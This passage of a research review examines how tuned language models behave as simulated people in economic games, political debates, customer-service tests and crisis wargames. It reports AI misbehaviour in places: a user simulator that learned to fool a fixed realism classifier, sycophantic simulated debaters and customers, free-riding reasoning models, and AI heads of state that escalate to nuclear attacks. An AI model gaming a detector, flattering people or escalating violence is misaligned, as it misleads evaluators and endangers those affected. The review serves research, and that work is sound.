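| Game not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Rescaling meant doubling every payoff and adding 1, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. The larger models kept cooperating through every change except the last, when the options were renamed Circle and Square and their cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. These rates are close to human rates in some experiments, but also to what a coin toss would give, so they aren't good evidence that neutral names make the models behave more like humans. The late surge inside the 8B model also disappeared.

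The 8B model, by contrast, defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated much more when it didn't, even though the payoffs were the same. It seems to have recognised the game by name and given the textbook answer, which is to defect. If tuning taught it to do this, tuning may have made it more likely to give that answer without making it less cooperative in general.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral names. Six of these had the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, and the three larger models cooperated in no more than 39% of rounds in any of the six. Removing the word "Cooperate" removed the constant cooperation, but it didn't make all the models play well. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

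Gao and Raffo's results complicate this account, because their models cooperated a lot even though the options were called Blue and Yellow. The study tested five small tuned models and used a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Qwen 2.5 7B chose Blue, the cooperative option, in every round, and Falcon and Gemma chose it more than 87% of the time. However, the prompt printed in the paper lists Blue first, so a model that simply preferred the first option would look perfectly cooperative. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's neutral games, the 8B model's internal readings did depend on which name came first.

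One of Gao and Raffo's findings is harder to explain by the order of the options. People cooperated less when their partners kept changing, but two of the models cooperated more, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. Gao and Raffo appear to have run only one 100-round game per model in each condition, and they report no significance tests, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

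### Step-by-step reasoning

The larger models also cooperated less when they could think before answering. The next table gives each model's average distance from the Nash equilibrium in the original prisoner's dilemma. A distance of 0 means both players always defected, and 2 means both always cooperated. If both cooperated equally often, the distance is twice their cooperation rate.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
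|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Optional private reasoning | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in almost every round, with no change to its training. The two Qwen models also moved most of the way to defection on average, though Qwen2.5-32B varied greatly between runs. When the prompt merely allowed private reasoning, the larger models varied more between runs and the 8B model cooperated more than before.

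A possible reason is that the prompt contained the textbook answer, in a sentence about the equilibrium. Removing that sentence made little difference to one-word answers, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't remove it from the step-by-step runs. A model that writes out its reasoning may follow that sentence, so it is hard to tell how far reasoning itself weakens cooperation.

### Text predictors with nothing at stake

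Downes, Milletich and Hirst offer an explanation that doesn't depend on post-training. They argue that cooperation is a problem only for someone whose interests can conflict with other people's. A fisherman who takes fewer fish gives something up, and he will go hungry if his neighbours don't do the same. A model that has learned to predict text about fishermen has never gained or lost anything from what they did.

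The text also omits much of the information the model would need. A story about a fisherman who held back usually leaves out what he would have earned by taking more, so the model can learn how such stories go without learning what made the choice hard. People mostly write approvingly of cooperation, so the model's simulated fishermen cooperate. On this view, preference training gives a model something like an interest in being a good assistant, but doesn't give it a fisherman's interest in the catch.

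The account predicts that base models will cooperate at least as much as tuned ones. Downes and colleagues cite the internal readings from the 8B model as support, but this evidence has all the limits of the original comparison. The account also depends on its assumption about what people approve of in their writing, because a model with nothing at stake could just as well defect or choose at random.

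To test part of the account, Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents using three tuned models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four agents shared a stock of materials for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units per period. In one condition, the prompt described payoffs that had no lasting effect. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units per period and was out of the game if its reserve reached zero. To last all eight periods, it had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 units per period. In the third, the prompt gave only the story.

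Afterwards, each remaining agent stated how much it would take at each of ten levels of taking by the others. A free rider would take the maximum whatever the others did. In an earlier experiment with people, about 30% were free riders. None of the 493 agents that answered in the pilot was a free rider. The other 47 had already run out of reserves, mostly because they took too little. They included 13 of the 60 Claude agents that had a reserve to maintain.

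The comparison with people is loose, because the 30% comes from a different game. Downes and colleagues also admit a more basic flaw in the environment, which contained no real dilemma. The program granted every request in full, even when the stock was too low to cover it, and refilled the stock to 30 units whenever it reached zero, so the stock could never collapse. One agent's greed could not hurt another, so there was nothing to free-ride on. By the paper's own argument, such an environment should produce no free riders.

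Some agents ran out of reserves when taking more would have left nobody worse off. Downes and colleagues still think this suggests that the agents followed the story in the prompt instead of the program's rules. But a person who read the same story might also have believed that the stock was in danger and held back.

The agents were not consistently unselfish either. When nothing carried over between periods, the Claude agents took about 18 units more in the last period, when restraint had no further purpose, than in the middle of the game. Keeping a reserve reduced this increase to 6 units.

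The lack of variety may also have arisen because all agents in a condition received the same prompt, and tuned models often give the same answer every time to the same prompt. Downes and colleagues call this the most plausible rival explanation and the least tested. Giving the agents different personas would help to test it. If free riders then appeared, the agents' lack of interests could not explain their earlier absence. The pilot also included no base models, so it does not directly show what post-training adds or removes.

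### Reasoning models that free-ride

Some tuned models cooperate less than people. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested ordinary chat models and OpenAI's early reasoning models in a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a player's payoff was

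(20 − c) + 1.6 · C / N

where c is the player's own contribution, C is the total and N is the number of players sharing the pool. With all seven in one pool, a player who contributes a token gets back only 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 of it. Yet if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

Before contributing, each player chose between two pools. Members of one pool received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. A reward cost one token and gave the other player one, while a punishment cost one and took away three. A player counted as a free rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer. The people in the table took part in a 2006 experiment that the game was based on.

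| | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
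| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models contributed least, and most of them produced some free riders. Three of the four ordinary models also contributed less than people did, and the fourth, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed only slightly more. Excess cooperation is therefore not a general property of tuned models, even of those without reasoning training.

Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. GPT-4o hardly punished anyone. A simulation with such agents could reproduce a fairly cooperative group but not how people keep it cooperative, which includes punishing free riders. Post-training for approval could explain the low rate of punishment, but the study included no base models to test this.

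Training that rewards kindness doesn't easily explain the free riding. The free riding does fit the idea that training on problems with correct answers pushes a model towards the textbook choice, which here is to contribute nothing. But more reasoning didn't simply make o3-mini more selfish. Of its three effort settings, high effort produced both the most free riders and the highest average contribution, because most players gave nearly everything and a minority gave almost nothing.

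Downes and colleagues regard the free riders as consistent with their account. They predict that better reasoning will move a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, which in this game is keeping the tokens. Reasoning training that favours textbook answers would also produce free riders, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. Running the game with one base model and with the version from each stage of its post-training would show when the free riders appear.

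## Political debates between simulated partisans

A political debate has no payoffs to maximise, so training on textbook answers can't easily explain how simulated debaters behave. Researchers instead check whether an agent keeps the opinion its persona prompt assigns. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found that simulated Republicans and Democrats drifted towards the view the model expressed when it was given no party. Later experiments confirm that simulated debaters often give way more easily than people do. The experiments conflict on whether debaters move towards the model's own view, and none isolates helpfulness and harmlessness training as the cause.

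### Republicans, Democrats and a default American

The team had the language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The stories gave the parties opposing positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the most divisive issues in a 2023 Pew survey. A "Default" agent had no story beyond "You are an American", and the team took its opinions to be the model's own.

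The agents spoke in turn, and each agent's prompt contained its story, the topic and the conversation so far. Before the debate and after each full round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The program kept these ratings out of the conversation, so agents couldn't see their own earlier ratings or anyone else's. The team ran each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the ratings.

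In the main experiments, with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the Default agent held its position and the partisans moved towards it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the Default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans moved a long way. On illegal immigration it took neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans moved mostly in the first round, and they also moved in debates without the Default agent. Two smaller open models gave similar results, though with Mistral 7B only the partisan further from the Default agent moved.

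In one printed debate on climate change, a Republican called Andrew first doubts that human activity is the only cause. By his last turn he is "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", although he still considers illegal immigration more urgent. He may be drifting towards the model's view of climate change, or the shift may only reflect the polite way an assistant would end a disagreement.

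Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they debated each other, as did pairs of Democrats, so politeness towards an opponent can't explain the change. People often do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of only Labour or only Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policies. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) also found that agents talked more, but did not polarise more, after a change to their instructions that should have increased group polarisation. However, the rating scale may exaggerate the contrast with people. An agent that starts near 0 or 10 has little room to become more extreme, so even random changes of opinion would look like moderation.

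### Training the model to hold another view

The drift alone is weak evidence that the model's lean changes the agents' views. Republican agents might soften their position on climate change with any model, because the scientific evidence makes their side harder to argue. To rule this out, researchers need to change the model's lean and keep everything else the same.

Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on answers from a partisan persona. They started from 10 neutrally worded questions about politics, had a model generate 90 more, and collected 20 answers to each from the persona. Training on these 2,000 answers took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. They then reran the debates with the original personas. After training on the Republican persona's answers, the agents rated climate change, gun violence and racism as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training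 on the Democrat persona's answers moved the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged.

Stronger training had a larger effect. In the debate on racism, the Default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 5.1 with the lightest training and to 1.9 with the heaviest. The heaviest training also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 49%. The team then added preference training with DPO, with Republican answers preferred and Democratic answers rejected. The rating fell to 0.4, while the knowledge score was still 57%. Preference training can therefore give a model a strong political lean if the preferences are partisan.

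This experiment is better evidence than the drift because the personas, topics and debate format stayed the same, so the difference must come from the training. It also shows that a political lean can affect agents prompted to hold the opposite view. But the training had the model answer as a Republican 2,000 times, so it may have learned to sound like one in any role. The experiment doesn't show where the original lean came from.

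### Convergence on accurate beliefs

On questions with a known answer, simulated groups tend to move towards the truth. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k discussed 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and gave its opinion, which a separate model scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The agents' opinions started evenly spread over the scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

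In some runs, the prompt also gave the agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. The table shows the agents' final opinions.

| Claim under discussion | Confirmation bias in prompt | Mean opinion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

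Without the bias, the agents firmly rejected false claims but only mildly accepted true ones. If a pull towards the truth and a general tendency to disagree add together, the agents' mean scores imply a pull of about 0.93 points towards the truth and 0.41 towards disagreement. The two effects oppose each other when a claim is true. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming was a hoax, they moved from 2 to −1.3. When all ten began by strongly denying that warming is real, they moved only from −2 to −1.2.

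The agents also tended to move towards the truth when they gave their opinion ten times without interacting, so interaction does not explain all of the convergence.

The prompt for strong confirmation bias told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. Under this prompt, opinions stayed about as varied as they had been at the start, at least for true claims. A tuned model can evidently play a stubborn person when explicitly told to be stubborn, but we can learn little about how people are persuaded from agents that are forbidden to change their minds.

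Chuang and colleagues list the use of models trained with RLHF as a limitation, because this training may have caused the convergence. Harmlessness training could make a model reject conspiracy theories, but it would do little to make it correct a false claim about the colour of the sky, one of the common-sense topics. By the same calculation as above, the pull towards the truth was about as strong for common-sense topics (1.17) as for scientific ones (1.15). The comparison is rough, with only five topics of each kind, but it suggests that knowledge or training for truthfulness matters more here than harmlessness training.

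Results on medical claims are harder to interpret. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) instructed campaign agents to argue for or against various claims. On contested claims and on genetically modified food, 76% to 100% of messages argued the assigned side. But 97% of messages from agents assigned to promote a false claim about the MMR vaccine argued that the claim was false. Either the model's knowledge of the evidence or safety training against medical misinformation could explain this.

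### Does the drift persist in newer models?

Simulated partisans keep their views much better on some newer models than on others. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents again shifted more than Democratic ones, and agents running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept to their political personas poorly. The Republicans moved towards the Democrats when the program announced that closing remarks were due, but continued to move right when it didn't. A fixed lean in the model would not predict that the direction of the shift depends on the debate's format.

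*Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that simulated communities shifted to the right with three of four models. Over eight rounds of interaction, the share that leaned right overall rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma-3n-E4B, from 52% to 67% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. Most GPT-4o-mini communities started on the left, so the shift was away from that model's initial lean. These results are evidence against a general rule that agents drift towards the model's own view.

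*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) is the most recent comparison. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and answered a six-item questionnaire after each round. Without discussion, agents with firmly committed personas all stayed on their assigned side, whichever of the five tested models they ran on. With discussion, only 60% of the agents running on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, stayed on their side. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained in two separate camps, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1.

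With less committed personas, the spread of opinions changed in some models even without discussion. The standard deviation of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14, while among GPT-4.1 agents it rose to 0.60. All these models are post-trained, so post-training doesn't always make simulated partisans moderate. The study included no people, so it can't show which model behaves most realistically.

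Simulated partisans may also lose their assigned views because persona instructions lose influence as a conversation grows longer, which doesn't require the model to have a political lean. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this as a widely documented problem. This explanation doesn't fit Taubenfeld and colleagues' results well, because their agents received their life stories again at every turn and still changed most in the first round.

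The other explanation is a general tendency to agree. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measured how far each turn in conversations between models agreed with the one before. The agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 by turns 18 to 20, and rebuttals fell by more than half. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), groups debated a statement that a boat was, or was not, still the same boat, and came to agree with it in either form. Raters' preference for agreeable replies could produce this tendency. It would explain why partisans converge, but two equally agreeable sides should meet halfway, and the Republicans in the original debates moved further than the Democrats.

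### Comparisons with real discussions

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, compared simulated discussions with human ones. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four. Each person gave a private opinion on a six-point scale before and after exchanging posts and messages with each of the other three. The researchers built a simulated version of each participant from their demographic details, first opinion and first post.

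In the test groups, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. People and twins both moved towards their partners' opinions, but the twins moved too far. One participant maintained throughout that mainstream news was biased and untrustworthy, while that participant's twin announced a "change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

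These people converged slightly, and so did others who read comments from their peers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people received three messages on topics such as universal basic income and, on average, moved slightly towards more balanced positions. Moderation in a simulated debate can therefore be realistic. The clearer fault is that the agents move too much. Similarly, in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated a chatbot set up to hold the opposite opinion, and their views shifted slightly while the chatbot's shifted substantially.

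In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated three Reddit discussions, each with 1,400 to 2,050 users. By the last step, the simulated attitudes were somewhat more one-sided and less varied than the real ones. The agents matched users' stances with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.63 out of 1. The team attributes these differences to training that lacks personalised emotional processing, but comparing agents with Reddit users can't test that explanation.

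### Source text, raters and facts

The political lean in the original debates has several possible sources. Factual knowledge could explain the Default agent's concern about climate change, but it doesn't settle how serious gun violence is. Harmlessness training might make a model more concerned about racism. A habit of calling every problem serious would look Democratic on three of the four topics and Republican on illegal immigration. The lean may also depend on the choice of topics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that the same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others.

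The text a model is trained on can change how it responds in a debate. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) replayed human debates with a model in place of one participant. Qwen3-8B's final positions showed a gap of 16.2 percentage points in favour of the left. The gap was 13.1 points in a version trained on Wikipedia and disappeared in one trained on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model.

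The preferences used in post-training can also change a model's stance, but the size of the effect depends on the method. In *Value Drifts* (2025), direct preference optimization (DPO) on data that favoured support for abortion raised the share of supportive answers by 0.85, and DPO on data that favoured opposition raised the share of opposing answers by 0.62. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF, changed these shares by no more than 0.01. Developers could therefore give a model a political lean through their choice of preference data, even if they were not trying to make it harmless.

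Outside the debate experiments, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that three base models already favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump and that their tuned versions favoured Biden more strongly. None of the debate experiments compared a base model with its tuned version. Taubenfeld and colleagues use "base models" to mean the models that their agents ran on, and their main one was tuned. Taillandier and colleagues say that alignment may push simulated people towards socially approved answers, but that this needs direct testing.

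*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) compared four models in simulated social networks. One of them, a pretrained Gemma model with a small set of additional fine-tuned weights, is the closest to a base model that has been used in a simulated discussion. Consensus rose slightly with the Gemma model, though this could easily be chance, and fell on average with the other three. If post-training were the main cause of convergence, the Gemma model should have resisted consensus more than the others, but the four also differ in size, developer and later training.

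## Simulated customers and chatbot users

Companies also use simulated people to test products such as customer-service agents. These tests need to cover whole conversations, in which each message depends on the last. Hiring people to talk to every new version is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. Any fault in the simulated customer then affects the agent's score. If the customer explains everything at once, stays polite and never gives up, the agent will usually seem better than it is.

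### Assistants in the role of the user

A good assistant gives complete, well-organised answers and goes along with what the user wants, but real users type as little as they can, leave things out and insist on what they came for. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that training a model to be an assistant makes it bad at playing the user. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to predict the user's next message, or that the user would leave, from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted.

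The team compared it with two OpenAI models playing users. The team prompted these models to be brief, spread the request over several messages and make occasional typos.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 15 | 1 | 64 |
| Stays in the user's role | 80% | 39% | 94% |
| Sticks to the original request | 89% | 71% | 95% |

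In the test of whether GPT-4o would stay in the role of the user, it asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o usually gave one, as an assistant would. In the test of whether it would stick to its request, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o often accepted. Naous and colleagues suspect sycophancy, which could result from raters' preference for agreement.

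They conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their results are mixed. GPT-4o, the stronger assistant, did worse than GPT-4o-mini on the three measures above but better on the paper's other three, including the variety of its opening messages. A safer conclusion is that a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

The paper also compares two base models with their assistant-tuned versions, and the results complicate the argument. Naous and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on real users' messages, which is lower when the model predicts them better. On the ChatGPT conversations, Llama3-8b had a perplexity of 48 as a base model and 21 after tuning, so the tuned version predicted users better, perhaps because the base model had trouble with the chat format. But when the team trained both kinds of model on users' messages, those that started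 from a base model ended up with lower perplexity. Assistant training seems to have an effect that this further training didn't fully remove.

Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not run this test with human users. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also add demands, but an assistant can also fail because the simulated user has described the task badly.

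### Comparisons with people on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a widely used set of 165 airline and shopping tasks for testing customer-service agents. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and a program then checks whether the agent has made the right changes to a database. In the study, 451 people in the United States and 31 models played the customers, and GPT-5.2 was the agent.

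The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were three words or shorter, compared with 29%. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, thanked the agent at the end, and finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised.

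Simulated customers also gave the agent some generous ratings afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Four models trained to simulate users or sound human had the opposite problem, because the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8b, scored 62 out of 100 on an index that combines similarity to people in behaviour, ratings and outcomes. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and people compared with one another scored 93. A low score for the tested agent therefore doesn't prove that the simulated customer was realistic.

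Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of model. They trained a tuned Llama model on users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole request and for fooling a classifier that distinguished real users from simulated ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps because the model soon learned to fool a fixed one by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

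A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the request, ended properly, passed some basic quality checks and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. The new model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46% of the time, compared with 14% for the best user model released earlier and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model prompted to act as a user. Real conversations passed 80% of the time. Requiring only one detector is lenient. The strictest detector, trained separately for each simulated user, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of being real of only 9%.

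Gul and colleagues also found that newer assistants prompted to simulate users still say too much in their first message. Real users gave 56% of their request in that message, while two prompted assistants gave 70% to 77%. *TRACER* (2026) likewise lists information overload and excessive cooperativeness among the reasons simulated customers don't pass for human.

Testing with simulated customers can also give an agent too low a score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited nine groups of people, most with about 40 members, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The team had chosen tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With people in the United States it was 45%, so the overall error was small, but the errors on particular tasks were much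 larger. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

Some of this pattern is probably luck. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the tasks with no successes were probably easier than they looked.

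Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded with 51% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, a difference that politeness can't explain. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. Even a simulated customer as patient as the average American would misrepresent at least one of these groups.

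### Customers who lose interest

The people in both τ-bench studies were carrying out an assigned task, so they had no reason to change their minds about wanting the product. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) instead used real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI agent sold memberships to parents looking for a match for their child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

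Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at several points and had a Claude model write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.40 points higher than the real ones for customers who never bought, and 0.09 points higher for buyers. Among non-buyers, 25% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In one conversation, the real customer wrote "Busy", but the simulated customer asked about the price.

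The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. A sales agent trained on such customers would learn to pitch too often for real ones.

Chen then told the model that the customer could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The simulated messages became 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the prompt only moved the error from one group to the other.

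This doesn't follow, because the model can't know who will buy. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One then writes "busy" and leaves, while the other asks about the price and buys. A perfect simulation would produce each reply half the time for both customers, so it would seem too keen for the one who left and too reluctant for the one who bought. The average over all customers is a fairer measure. With buyers weighted at 28%, their share of the full set of conversations, the new prompt cut the average excess from about 0.31 points to 0.02. The test covered only 200 conversations, but it suggests that a prompt can remove much of the excess interest.

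Prompting worked less well for Zhou and colleagues. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the model now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity score fell from 71 to 65.

Neither Chen nor Zhou and colleagues tested a base model, so their results don't show whether assistant training causes the excess cooperation.

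### When the error affects a comparison

An error that is the same for every product may do little harm. If simulated customers add ten points to every agent's score, a company can still tell which agent is best. *Wrong Together* (2026) recommends checking levels and differences separately, because subtracting one group's result from another's can cancel part of an error they share.

Some comparisons made with simulated users agree well with those made with real people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested AI interviewers on simulated and real participants, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.74 or higher on 10 of 12 measures. Simulated users may not need to sound human for such comparisons to work. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well simulated users of search systems passed for human and how well they ranked the systems.

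Chen found that simulated customers overreacted to sales pitches but not to neutral questions, so a comparison that relied on them would be biased towards the agent that pitches more. A comparison can also fail because the two products end up tested on different people.

### User drift

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this problem user drift. Their example tests two health coaches with the same persona prompt, which describes the user only as a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other gives general advice. The model simulating the man has to fill in what the prompt leaves out, so it may infer that he is a serious athlete when talking to the first coach and that he is not very active when talking to the second.

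Suppose 30% of such men are serious athletes and the two coaches are equally good. The athletes are harder to please and rate either coach 6 out of 10, while the other men rate either coach 8.

| | Serious athletes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real trial, technical coach | 30% | 7.4 |
| Real trial, general coach | 30% | 7.4 |
| Simulation, technical coach | 80% | 6.4 |
| Simulation, general coach | 10% | 7.8 |

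The simulation favours the general coach by 1.4 points, although no man of either type prefers him. In symbols, the simulated average for coach a is

Σₓ E[rating | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L)

where L is the persona prompt and x stands for the traits it leaves out. In a randomised trial, the last term is P(x | L), because chance decides which coach a man gets and his traits were fixed beforehand. A language model has learned from text in which athletes seek out technical conversations, so the conversation is evidence about the man. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study, in which the groups may have differed from the start.

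To detect drift, they ask the simulated user about something the treatment couldn't have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the model is simulating different people in each. They tried this with several models in an opinion survey that opened with a leading statement, and in conversations with an agent that praised or criticised a book or film. Most experiments used 100 personas, with 30 trials each.

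The answers differed between conditions in many of the tests, partly by chance. With 30 trials per condition, the measured frequency of a trait that half the simulated users have would differ by about 10 percentage points on average even without drift. Some of the questions were also about political views, which a leading statement might change in real people, so the answers about race and citizenship are clearer evidence of drift.

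Adding traits to the persona prompt often reduced the drift, but in the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it for several models. Traits closely related to the treatment and the outcome worked better, so in the coaching example, the prompt should state how often the man exercises before it gives his income.

Drift doesn't require training in helpfulness, because a base model should also infer that a man in a technical conversation about physical training is probably an athlete. Lin and colleagues didn't compare base models with their tuned versions, so nobody knows whether post-training increases or reduces drift. They suggest that models that are better at drawing inferences may drift more. The two smallest models drifted very little in the film test, which fits this, but one of them drifted the most in the survey.

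Excess agreeableness and drift can occur together, but they have different effects and remedies. An agreeable simulated man rates both coaches too highly, but the comparison between them may still be valid. Drift can reverse the comparison even if every simulated man is as critical as a real one. Telling the model to be blunt might correct the ratings, but it wouldn't stop the man from becoming an athlete in his conversation with one coach and not the other. Stating that he runs twice a month would keep that trait the same in both conversations, but he might still thank each coach for advice he doesn't intend to follow.

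## Simulated international crises

In crisis games, models with helpfulness and harmlessness training that play heads of state arm themselves, threaten their neighbours and sometimes launch nuclear weapons. If the same training makes simulated customers too patient, one might have expected these leaders to be too reluctant to fight. Most of these studies have no human players, so they cannot show that people in the same position would have been less violent.

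### Eight nations and a base model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) included a base model in its simulation. Eight agents, all running on the same model, each governed a nation for 14 simulated days. The nations were named after colours, and their goals sometimes conflicted. Each day, every agent wrote down its private reasoning, sent messages and chose up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone. The prompt included a warning that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

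The team sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation scores −2, status-quo actions 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's escalation score for the day is the sum of the scores of its actions. The table shows averages over ten runs of a neutral scenario, in which nobody has attacked anyone at the start.

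| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
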